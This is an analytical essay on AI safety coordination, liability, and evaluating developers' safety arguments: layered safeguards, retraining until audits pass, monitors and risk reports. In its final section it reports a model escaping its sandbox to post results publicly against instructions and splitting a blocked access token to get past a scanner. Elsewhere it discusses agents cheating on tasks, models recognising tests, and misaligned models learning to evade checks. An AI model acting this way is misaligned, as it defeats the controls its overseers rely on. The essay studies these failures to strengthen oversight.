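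This makes the 75% in the table look optimistic. Cornes and Hartley note that experiments haven't supported the assumption that people settle on the best available outcome. They also study a series of milder rules that get closer and closer to the weakest-link rule. Each milder rule has a single outcome, and they find that these outcomes don't typically approach the best one either.

A binding promise could replace some of the missing trust. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), players commit in advance to a rule for responding to the others' efforts. The rule that stands out for weakest-link games is to match the lowest effort among the others. A player who commits to this rule can't lose by trusting somebody who then shirks. AI companies have no simple way to enforce such a promise, partly because outsiders can't directly measure a company's safety effort.

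### Matching AI risks to the rules

One test for a weakest-link risk is whether careful people can protect themselves from careless ones. Brooks describes a nervous islander who could do this by building a private dike. If two owners each build their own, they need five lengths of dike in total, even if the second uses the first owner's wall between them, while a shared dike around the island needs only four. Brooks also doubts another standard example, the wartime convoy, which supposedly protected all its ships only if it moved at the speed of the slowest. In practice, a convoy would leave behind a ship with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic alone because it was fast.

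A bank can protect itself against a rival's reckless hacking agent by fixing its software and disconnecting systems that don't need to be online. It can do little to protect itself if someone uses a model to make a pandemic virus, or if an AI that no one can control gains power over whole countries. Those risks come closer to the weakest-link rule because one developer can cause the harm for everyone.

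*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) uses all three rules. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues treat basic safety and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. They class work on common standards for assessing safety as total effort because it needs many contributors. They class breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified, as best shot. They warn that calling safety a global good can dilute responsibility, because most of the danger comes from a few companies and states.

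AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, likewise compared the technical problem of safe superintelligence to asteroid defense, where one country's success protects the rest. But it put the temptation to race, or to keep the benefits for one country, in a separate category, "mutual restraint", where safety depends on everybody refraining from something. Its example of successful mutual restraint is the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

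But a discovery rarely protects everyone by itself. One lab can invent a better way to detect deception in models, but each developer then has to use it. Finding the method follows the best-shot rule, while adopting it may follow the weakest-link rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which suggests that adopting a method is often harder than finding it. Sharing can also backfire because some safety advances make models more capable as well, as Blomquist and colleagues point out.

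The pure minimum also leaves out the danger from the careful developer's own models. On the island, one sea tests every dike, so anything above the lowest is wasted. But two AI companies run different models, and either can fail on its own. If their failures are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is closer to

P = (1 − e^−x₁) × (1 − e^−x₂)

With the earlier values of 20 and 4 and unit costs, in the best outcome the developers can sustain, the careful one makes its own models 93% safe and the less careful one reaches 73%. Together they avoid disaster 68% of the time, which is worse than the 75% under the minimum rule because there are now two ways to fail. If the careful developer cut its effort to match its rival, the figure would drop to 54%.

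This matters for promises that depend on what rivals do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. On the island, this would make sense because the extra height protects nobody. But if each company's models are a separate source of danger, relaxing safeguards adds a second weak point. Anthropic could reply that a strict developer that loses the market has no influence, but this argument is about competition and needs its own evidence.

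Mengesha proposes that a public authority collect plans from AI companies, cloud providers and governments stating what each would do in particular emergencies. This would help with the problem the students faced, because each party would know more about what the others intend. Mengesha also suggests that companies put up money they would lose if they failed to act as promised, which would make their plans more credible.

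### How far apart developers are

The choice between the rules matters more because developers differ in how careful they are. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so models from the same company can also differ greatly. A company's weakest link may be an older or cheaper model rather than the flagship its safety report describes.

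The score to look at depends on the risk. If one cheating agent could cause the harm for everyone, it is the 62.8%. If the harm builds up with each incident, as with faulty code or faked test results, usage matters as well. Suppose the best model handles 90% of tasks and the worst handles 10%. Agents then cheat on 7% of all tasks, and the worst model accounts for nine tenths of the cheating. Halving its rate would prevent almost nine times as many cases as halving the best model's rate. (Cheating in a test is a long way from disaster, so these numbers show how much developers differ rather than how dangerous they are.)

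Developers differ much less in capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the developer's monitoring and can try to train away its refusals. If a leading company blocks a dangerous use of its newest model, a model without that block may be able to do the same thing about three months later. The lag for a particular danger could be longer or shorter than on general benchmarks. But for misuse, the leading company's restraint mainly provides a delay, and its value depends on what others do in the meantime, such as repairing software or stockpiling vaccines.

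Racing makes the weakest developer weaker. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. In Varian's model, this means a developer gives up more by choosing safety when it is behind. A race is harder to fix than the students' game because a developer may profit from being the only one that doesn't slow down. Trust would have been enough for the students, since a student gained nothing by choosing 1 when everyone else chose 7.

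*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed, from a full pause to a full race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle. In the strategy the paper studies, a firm that is behind always races, which doesn't advance the frontier until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Firms that are level pause together if they aren't too far ahead of safety research, and race if they are. If real companies behaved this way, a joint pause would be easiest to start early, before they had gone so far that each preferred to keep racing.

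### Making careless developers pay

Liability tries to make a developer count other people's losses as its own. Under total effort Varian's solution is simple. If the disaster happens, the developer with the cheapest safety work pays the other's loss, whether or not it was careful. This is strict liability. In the example, a careful developer that owes its rival 4 has 24 at stake instead of 20, so it raises safety to 95.8%, the best level for the two. The rival has full compensation and makes no effort, but under total effort it wasn't needed anyway. (Varian's printed formula adds the payment where it should subtract it, though the condition derived from it is correct.)

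Under weakest link, the same rule fails. A developer that expects full compensation has no reason to make an effort, and if its effort falls to zero, so does everyone's safety. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only a developer that falls short of it has to pay. With the standard at 91.7%, the less careful developer would owe 20 after a disaster if it fell short and nothing if it complied. It chooses to comply, and so does the more careful developer. Other outcomes remain possible, but the standard gives each developer a level of effort to expect from the other.

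The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer. Varian's objection to strict liability concerns victims whose own effort is one of the links, so it doesn't apply to most third parties. A hospital might neglect its computer security if it expected an AI company to pay for any break-in, so it would make sense to look at the hospital's care too. But people who catch an engineered virus had no safety work to neglect. For harm to such bystanders, strict liability can work even when any one developer could cause the disaster, provided that the developer responsible pays.

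A bigger difficulty is that the developer may not have enough money to pay for the damage. Suppose a disaster would cost outsiders 1,000 and the developer itself 4. If the developer had to pay for everything, it would aim for 99.9% safety. If it would go bankrupt after paying 50, it would aim for only 98.1%, and the risk would be almost 19 times as high. A negligence rule can work when the developer has less money, because a developer that meets the standard owes nothing. With the standard at 99.9%, the developer would comply as long as it could pay about 370 of the 1,000. With only 50 to lose, it would ignore the standard and again stop at 98.1%.

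Negligence also requires a court to know how careful a developer was and how careful it should have been, and the standard of care keeps changing as models improve. The government evaluators that the draft would place inside AI companies could supply some of this evidence, but most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, six times the lag that Raschka calculated. An American court would also have trouble collecting from a foreign company, or from an anonymous person who altered a downloaded model. If a disaster left no court to sue in, the threat of damages would deter nobody, so any rule about care would have to take effect before the harm, for example through inspections or a license to release the model.

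## Judging published safety arguments

A reader of a published safety argument has to judge both the system and the reasoning about it. Layers are parts of the system, whereas a leg of the argument is a line of reasoning meant to support the safety conclusion on its own. Suppose a developer argues that its monitor works because it caught 95% of the attacks testers staged and because six months of use produced no known incident. The argument has two legs, but both are about the system's only layer. The second leg may make us more confident in the 95% figure, but it doesn't make the monitor catch more attacks.

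One leg can also cover several layers, as when a developer stages attacks on the whole stack and reports how many got through. Some legs describe no layer at all. For example, a developer may argue that the model isn't capable of a harmful task. That is a reason to expect no harm, but nobody built the incapability as a safeguard, and the next model may be capable of the task.

Engineers who certify critical software often support one claim with two legs, such as test results and a mathematical verification of the code. They hope the two legs won't share the same flaws. Littlewood and Wright (2007) modeled such a pair in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*. In one reasonably plausible example, the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they found that adding a second leg can sometimes lower confidence, even when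 that leg fully supports the claim.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and the testing software has a 10% chance of being broken. Broken software reports a clean result whatever the model does. Working software gives an unsafe model a clean result 1% of the time. It gives a safe model a clean result only 30% of the time, because it usually raises a few false alarms.

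After one clean result, the chance that the model is unsafe falls from 20% to 6.9%. A second team then runs its own tests with the same software and also gets a clean result, and the chance rises to 12.1%. Working software so rarely gives two clean results that this software is probably broken, and if it is, neither result is evidence of safety. With separate software, a second clean result would have lowered the chance to 2.1%.

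It helps to check which assumptions two legs of a safety argument share. In arguments about AI, both legs often rely on the same classifier to decide what counts as harmful, or on the belief that the model can't tell a test from real use.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is right. The full risk has two parts:

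p(harm) = p(harm if the argument is sound) × p(sound) + p(harm if it is flawed) × p(flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million. We think the argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and without the argument we would have put the risk at 5%. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, to our estimate of the risk. That is 500 times the developer's figure. Even if the developer improved its safeguards until the calculated risk was zero, our estimate would still be one in 2,000. The chance of a flaw sets a minimum for our estimate, whatever risk the developer claims, but this minimum is lower than the chance of a flaw because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

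A second argument can lower the floor on risk if it has different flaws. Suppose either of two arguments would be enough alone, and each has a 1% chance of being flawed. If their flaws are independent, both are flawed one time in 10,000, and the risk falls to about six in a million. But if half of each argument's chance of error comes from an assumption they share, the risk is still about one in 4,000.

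Ord and colleagues give the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute, and rechecking their arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake.

AI developers have made errors of this kind too, though with much less dramatic results. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, the company then retroactively worsened its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. During those months, any argument that relied on the classifier had a false premise. In April, three days after publishing the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified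 that its red-teaming had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Anthropic deserves credit for both corrections, but errors like these make it hard to believe that a long argument about a new kind of system has only a one in a million chance of being wrong.

### What the stated strategies promise

OpenAI's 2025 claim that all its layers would have to fail covers several kinds of safeguards. Some are parts of training, which teaches the model to hold safety values, handle conflicting instructions, stay reliable under uncertainty and resist hostile inputs. The others are monitoring after release, open-source intelligence (searching public sources for signs of a threat) and information security.

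That looks like seven layers. But the first four all shape one model, so they may well fail together, and the other three protect against different things. On a plain reading, their coverage looks something like this:

| Harm | Training | Monitoring after release | Open-source intelligence | Information security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer gets help with a weapon | Covers it | Covers it | May find traces later | Does not cover it |
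| An agent tampers with OpenAI's own code | Covers it | Only if it includes internal use | Does not cover it | May limit the agent's access |
| A thief copies the model and runs it elsewhere | The thief can try to undo it | Does not cover it | May find traces later | Covers the theft |

In every row, the harm can occur after fewer failures than the full list suggests. In the last row, one failure of information security may be enough.

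OpenAI also writes that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps, but it gives no failure rates and no evidence that the gaps are in different places. This leaves open Mowshowitz's objection that a model able to beat one layer could probably beat most of the others. OpenAI says it tests components both individually and end to end, and comparing the two sets of results would do much to answer the objection. The 2025 statement is a summary of principles, so it would be unfair to expect all this from it, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's layers fail separately.

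Coverage is easier to check than independence, at least for someone with access. OpenAI's internal monitoring did not cover training runs that use reinforcement learning when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research began reviewing it in July 2026, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). By October, OpenAI was monitoring every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

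Google DeepMind's 2025 strategy for misaligned AI specifies more exactly how its two lines of defense should combine. Training and better oversight should produce an aligned model, and if they don't, monitoring and access controls should limit the harm a misaligned model can do. The strategy plans the second line on the assumption that the first has failed, which is the right way to design a layer. This also demands strong evidence, because a monitor's record with well-behaved models reveals little about how it would perform against a model trying to evade it. Google DeepMind sees no fundamental barrier to AI surpassing human level, so the second line can't rely on models staying too weak to defeat it.

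The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, favors combining safeguards because each has weaknesses, but this general advice isn't evidence about any one developer's safeguards.

### Retraining until the checks pass

Some layers protect people from a bad model by sending it back for more training. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, compares this to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a particular attempt will work, and would rather get good at noticing when it hasn't. When an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary and tries again. The developer also monitors the model after release, as a second set of bumpers, and looks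 for the cause of any serious warning.

Bowman doesn't expect any one check to be reliable enough, but hopes a developer can build half a dozen or so, largely independent of one another, that no model in the relevant range of ability can subvert all at once. To subvert them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving a trace in its written reasoning or in the internal patterns that researchers can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities from staged ones while people regularly spot-checked its work. The plan is stronger because these obstacles are fairly different from one another.

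How likely it is that a model which passes every check is still misaligned depends heavily on how often training goes well. Suppose misaligned models pass all the checks 1% of the time and aligned ones pass 90% of the time. If 1% of training runs produce an aligned model, then out of 10,000 runs there are 9,900 misaligned models, of which 99 pass, and 100 aligned models, of which 90 pass. More than half of the models that pass are misaligned. In general,

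p(misaligned if it passes) = 0.01 × m / (0.01 × m + 0.9 × (1 − m))

where m is the share of runs that produce a misaligned model.

| Runs that produce an aligned model | Average number of runs until a model passes | Chance that a passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 10 | 9.1% |
| 1% | 53 | 52% |

The checks are equally good in every row, so a developer who reports only that its audits catch 99% of misaligned models has left out the number that matters most, which is the share of training runs that turn out well. Nobody knows that share, but the middle column helps in estimating it. Good runs may well be common if the first or second model passes, but they are probably rare if the developer needed fifty attempts. A published argument should state how many earlier versions failed the checks and what the developer changed each time.

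The table treats each run as independent of earlier ones. In practice, the developer changes the training after a failure, and the change may remove the misalignment or only the evidence of it. Bowman warns that each round puts some selection pressure on the checks, so a model that finally passes may have learned to evade them. If misaligned models pass 10% of the time after many rounds instead of 1%, the chance that a passing model is misaligned rises from 1.1% to 10% when half of all runs produce aligned models, and from 52% to 92% when one in a hundred does.

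No one knows how fast this happens. Bowman thinks that a developer with excellent versions of all the checks might run thousands of rounds without much damage, but that with only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many. One precaution is to add new checks late in the process, so that training has had no chance to adapt to them.

Six independent checks would achieve the 1% pass rate even if each missed 46% of misaligned models. The assumption of independence is the weak point. If 5% of misaligned models recognize every test and pass all six checks, about 6% of misaligned models pass overall. If half of the runs produce aligned models, this raises the chance that a passing model is misaligned from 1.1% to 6.2%.

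Bowman describes a warning sign for this: a model clearly misbehaves in a staged trap but appears harmless when its internals are inspected. A developer can look for such cases with almost no extra work by looking up a model's results on the other five checks whenever one check catches it. The developer can use those records to count joint failures, except for models that all six checks missed.

For aligned models, the six checks form a chain, because a single false alarm sends a good model back. If each check raises a false alarm on 5% of aligned models, only 74% will pass all six. For 90% to pass, the false alarm rate per check can be at most about 1.7%. A developer who adds checks will therefore be tempted to make each one less sensitive.

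Bowman also wants red teams who know every check to try to build a misaligned model that passes them all. If a team succeeds, the checks aren't good enough, but Bowman counts a failed attempt as only indirect evidence of safety, because there are far more ways to be misaligned than a red team can try.

The plan is for early systems at roughly the level of human experts, and Bowman expects it to start failing once models reason much better than people do. Training may then stop producing aligned models, which would move the developer down the table. Models that understand AI safety better than their auditors may also get around the checks in ways no human tester would have thought of, which would raise the 1%. Bowman hopes that by then earlier models will be doing much of the safety research.

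One of the obstacles, monitoring, may already be getting less effective. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

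The 96% rate of suspicion in tests doesn't settle whether the model can tell tests from real use. If the model were also suspicious in 96% of real tasks, its suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart. But if it were suspicious in only 5% of real tasks, and misbehaved only when it wasn't suspicious, it could misbehave in 95% of real tasks and 4% of tests. The tests would then understate the problem by a factor of about 24. A developer who publishes the rate of suspicion in tests should also publish the rate in real use.

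### When one leg carries the weight

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, up from "very low" in its previous report. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds and gives two reasons for reassurance about each.

| Kind of misalignment | Why there should be little to stop | How likely the safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe |
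|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, in certain situations only | Expected harm is low | Likely |

An OR gate joins the rows, because any kind of misalignment could cause the harm. Within a row, both reasons have to fail, so each row looks like defense in depth.

But every row of the table also depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without being noticed. Anthropic has seen no severe hidden misalignment and concludes that there probably isn't any, which follows only if it would have noticed such misalignment. The safeguards also depend on monitors noticing what the model does. If the claim about covert capabilities is false, both reasons in every row become weaker.

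Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that if the claim is true, there is a 5% chance of severe misalignment and a 10% chance that the safeguards miss it, for a risk of 0.5%. If the claim is false, those chances rise to 30% and 80%, for a risk of 24%. With a 5% chance that the claim is false, the total risk is 1.7%, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the case where the claim is false. If a more capable model raises the chance that the claim is false to 20%, the total risk roughly triples to 5.2%, although every test may still give the same result. Anthropic's listed limitations of its argument include the possibility of stronger covert capabilities and of sudden changes in relevant capabilities with scale.

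Anthropic also disclosed some lapses that bear on this claim, which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. One was exposing models' written reasoning to grading during training. If this made the reasoning look harmless, it would weaken the alignment audits and the monitors at once, since both read it. In another lapse, agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

METR reviewed this part of Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because alignment training or safeguards would have prevented a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect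 a higher risk.

An argument of this kind claims that the model probably can't cause the catastrophe, that it probably wouldn't try to, and that the safeguards would probably stop it if it did. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model can cause the catastrophe, a 20% chance that such a model would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would then miss it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.2%. The next table shows how the risk changes as models improve, for these figures and for a developer with much better evidence for the last two claims.

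| Chance that the model is capable enough | Would try 20%, safeguards miss 50% | Would try 1%, safeguards miss 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.1% |

In the top row, both developers can truthfully report a low risk. The difference between them matters only later, when the capability leg no longer holds. A reader can see that difference in advance by setting the first factor to 100% and calculating the remaining risk. The capability leg is also the only one the developer is working to remove, since its business is making models more capable.

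Safety arguments have relied heavily on models' limited capabilities for some time. In a pilot report on its models from the summer of 2025, Anthropic (2025) was strongly reassured about harms that would require long, highly reliable work without detection, and less reassured about others. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because of limited capabilities.

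Other parts of a safety argument can depend on a model's limited capabilities without seeming to. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that an alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals, and that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment, partly because it wasn't reliable on complex tasks. If a later model is reliable on such tasks, both the capability argument and the alignment argument weaken. METR (2026) reviewed the report in March and disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which the model's awareness of being tested might have reduced.

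The capability argument weakened sooner in Anthropic's case about automated research, which concerns the danger that AI speeds up AI development too much. By the time of its February 2026 report, models were doing so well on the company's tests that the tests could no longer show a limit to their abilities. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how the finding of low risk then rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Because they all worked at one company and used the same models, their answers can't be counted as 16 independent pieces of evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

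An outside review adds a separate leg to a safety argument only if the reviewers have evidence of their own. Jurkovic and colleagues worked entirely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so they could find bad reasoning but had little chance of finding a fact that Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although it didn't remove anything. Even so, examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

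Reviewers sometimes get much more information than is published. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for the November review. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) had three weeks in which they could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions and interview about a dozen OpenAI staff. Such a review can show that a developer is mistaken about its own system, but it can go out of date quickly. This one covered the monitoring as it was on July 21 and not the changes then in progress.

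### A checklist applied to OpenAI's long-running model

These questions should work for most published safety arguments:

1. What is the harm, and what uses of the model does the argument cover?
2. How many layers stand on each route?
3. What do the layers or the legs share?
4. Where do the failure rates come from?
5. Could something search for the gap, and what happens after a failed attempt?
6. What is left if the strongest leg is removed?
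7. What would make the developer stop?

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is a good argument to try them on, because it describes the company's failures in some detail. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox so that it could post its results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only on the company's internal chat. In another, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token into two pieces to disguise it and rejoined them later.

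OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards around defense in depth. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions and retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the full sequence of actions instead of single actions and can pause a session, and it gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then restored limited internal access.

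The harm here is the model taking unwanted actions without permission. OpenAI claims only that limited internal use is acceptable, so its argument is not a case for releasing the model to the public.

The four safeguards make up fewer than four layers. When the monitor detects something suspicious, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The monitor, the pause and the user's improved view are therefore mostly parts of one layer, which fails if a busy user lets the model continue without checking properly. Training is another layer, and the tests are a third if OpenAI would hold back a model that failed them. The sandbox may count as a fourth, although this model had already escaped it once.

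All of the new evidence comes from the same incidents. OpenAI built its tests from them and evaluated the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before, so both omit any kind of misbehavior that nobody noticed the first time. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that a developer should support separate claims about a monitor, including that it covers every internal use, that it would detect a rogue deployment, and that the developer can trust the monitor itself. The replays provide evidence about detection but little about coverage or trust.

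In the replays, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI doesn't say how many replays there were. If there were 20 and none had a serious miss, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%.

One of the misses also makes the severity rating look lenient. The monitor missed a command from the model that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. Little harm resulted because the command timed out before it ran, but the next one might not. To judge a safeguard, it would be better to rate missed actions by the harm they could have caused.

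This model searches for gaps, at least in the limited sense that it keeps trying to complete its task. The token trick shows that it could work out what was blocking it and try something else. Knowing the monitor's worst blind spot is therefore more useful than knowing its average over a few replays. Pausing the session can end the search after one failed attempt, but only if the user doesn't let the model continue. OpenAI has been tuning the system to interrupt less often, which is reasonable because users stop paying attention to constant alarms. But each adjustment could reopen a gap, so the replays need repeating afterward.

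The strongest evidence is probably that OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. But this evidence depends on the monitor, because OpenAI would observe a circumvention only if the monitor detected it. Without the monitor, the argument rests on a retrained model and a better set of tests, and the previous tests had missed the problem entirely. That may be enough for a small group of users who watch their sessions closely, but it isn't enough for wide, unsupervised use.

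OpenAI paused this model when it misbehaved, which is better evidence of its willingness to pause than a promise would be. It writes that developers need the ability to pause or roll back a model, but doesn't say what result would make it use that ability again.
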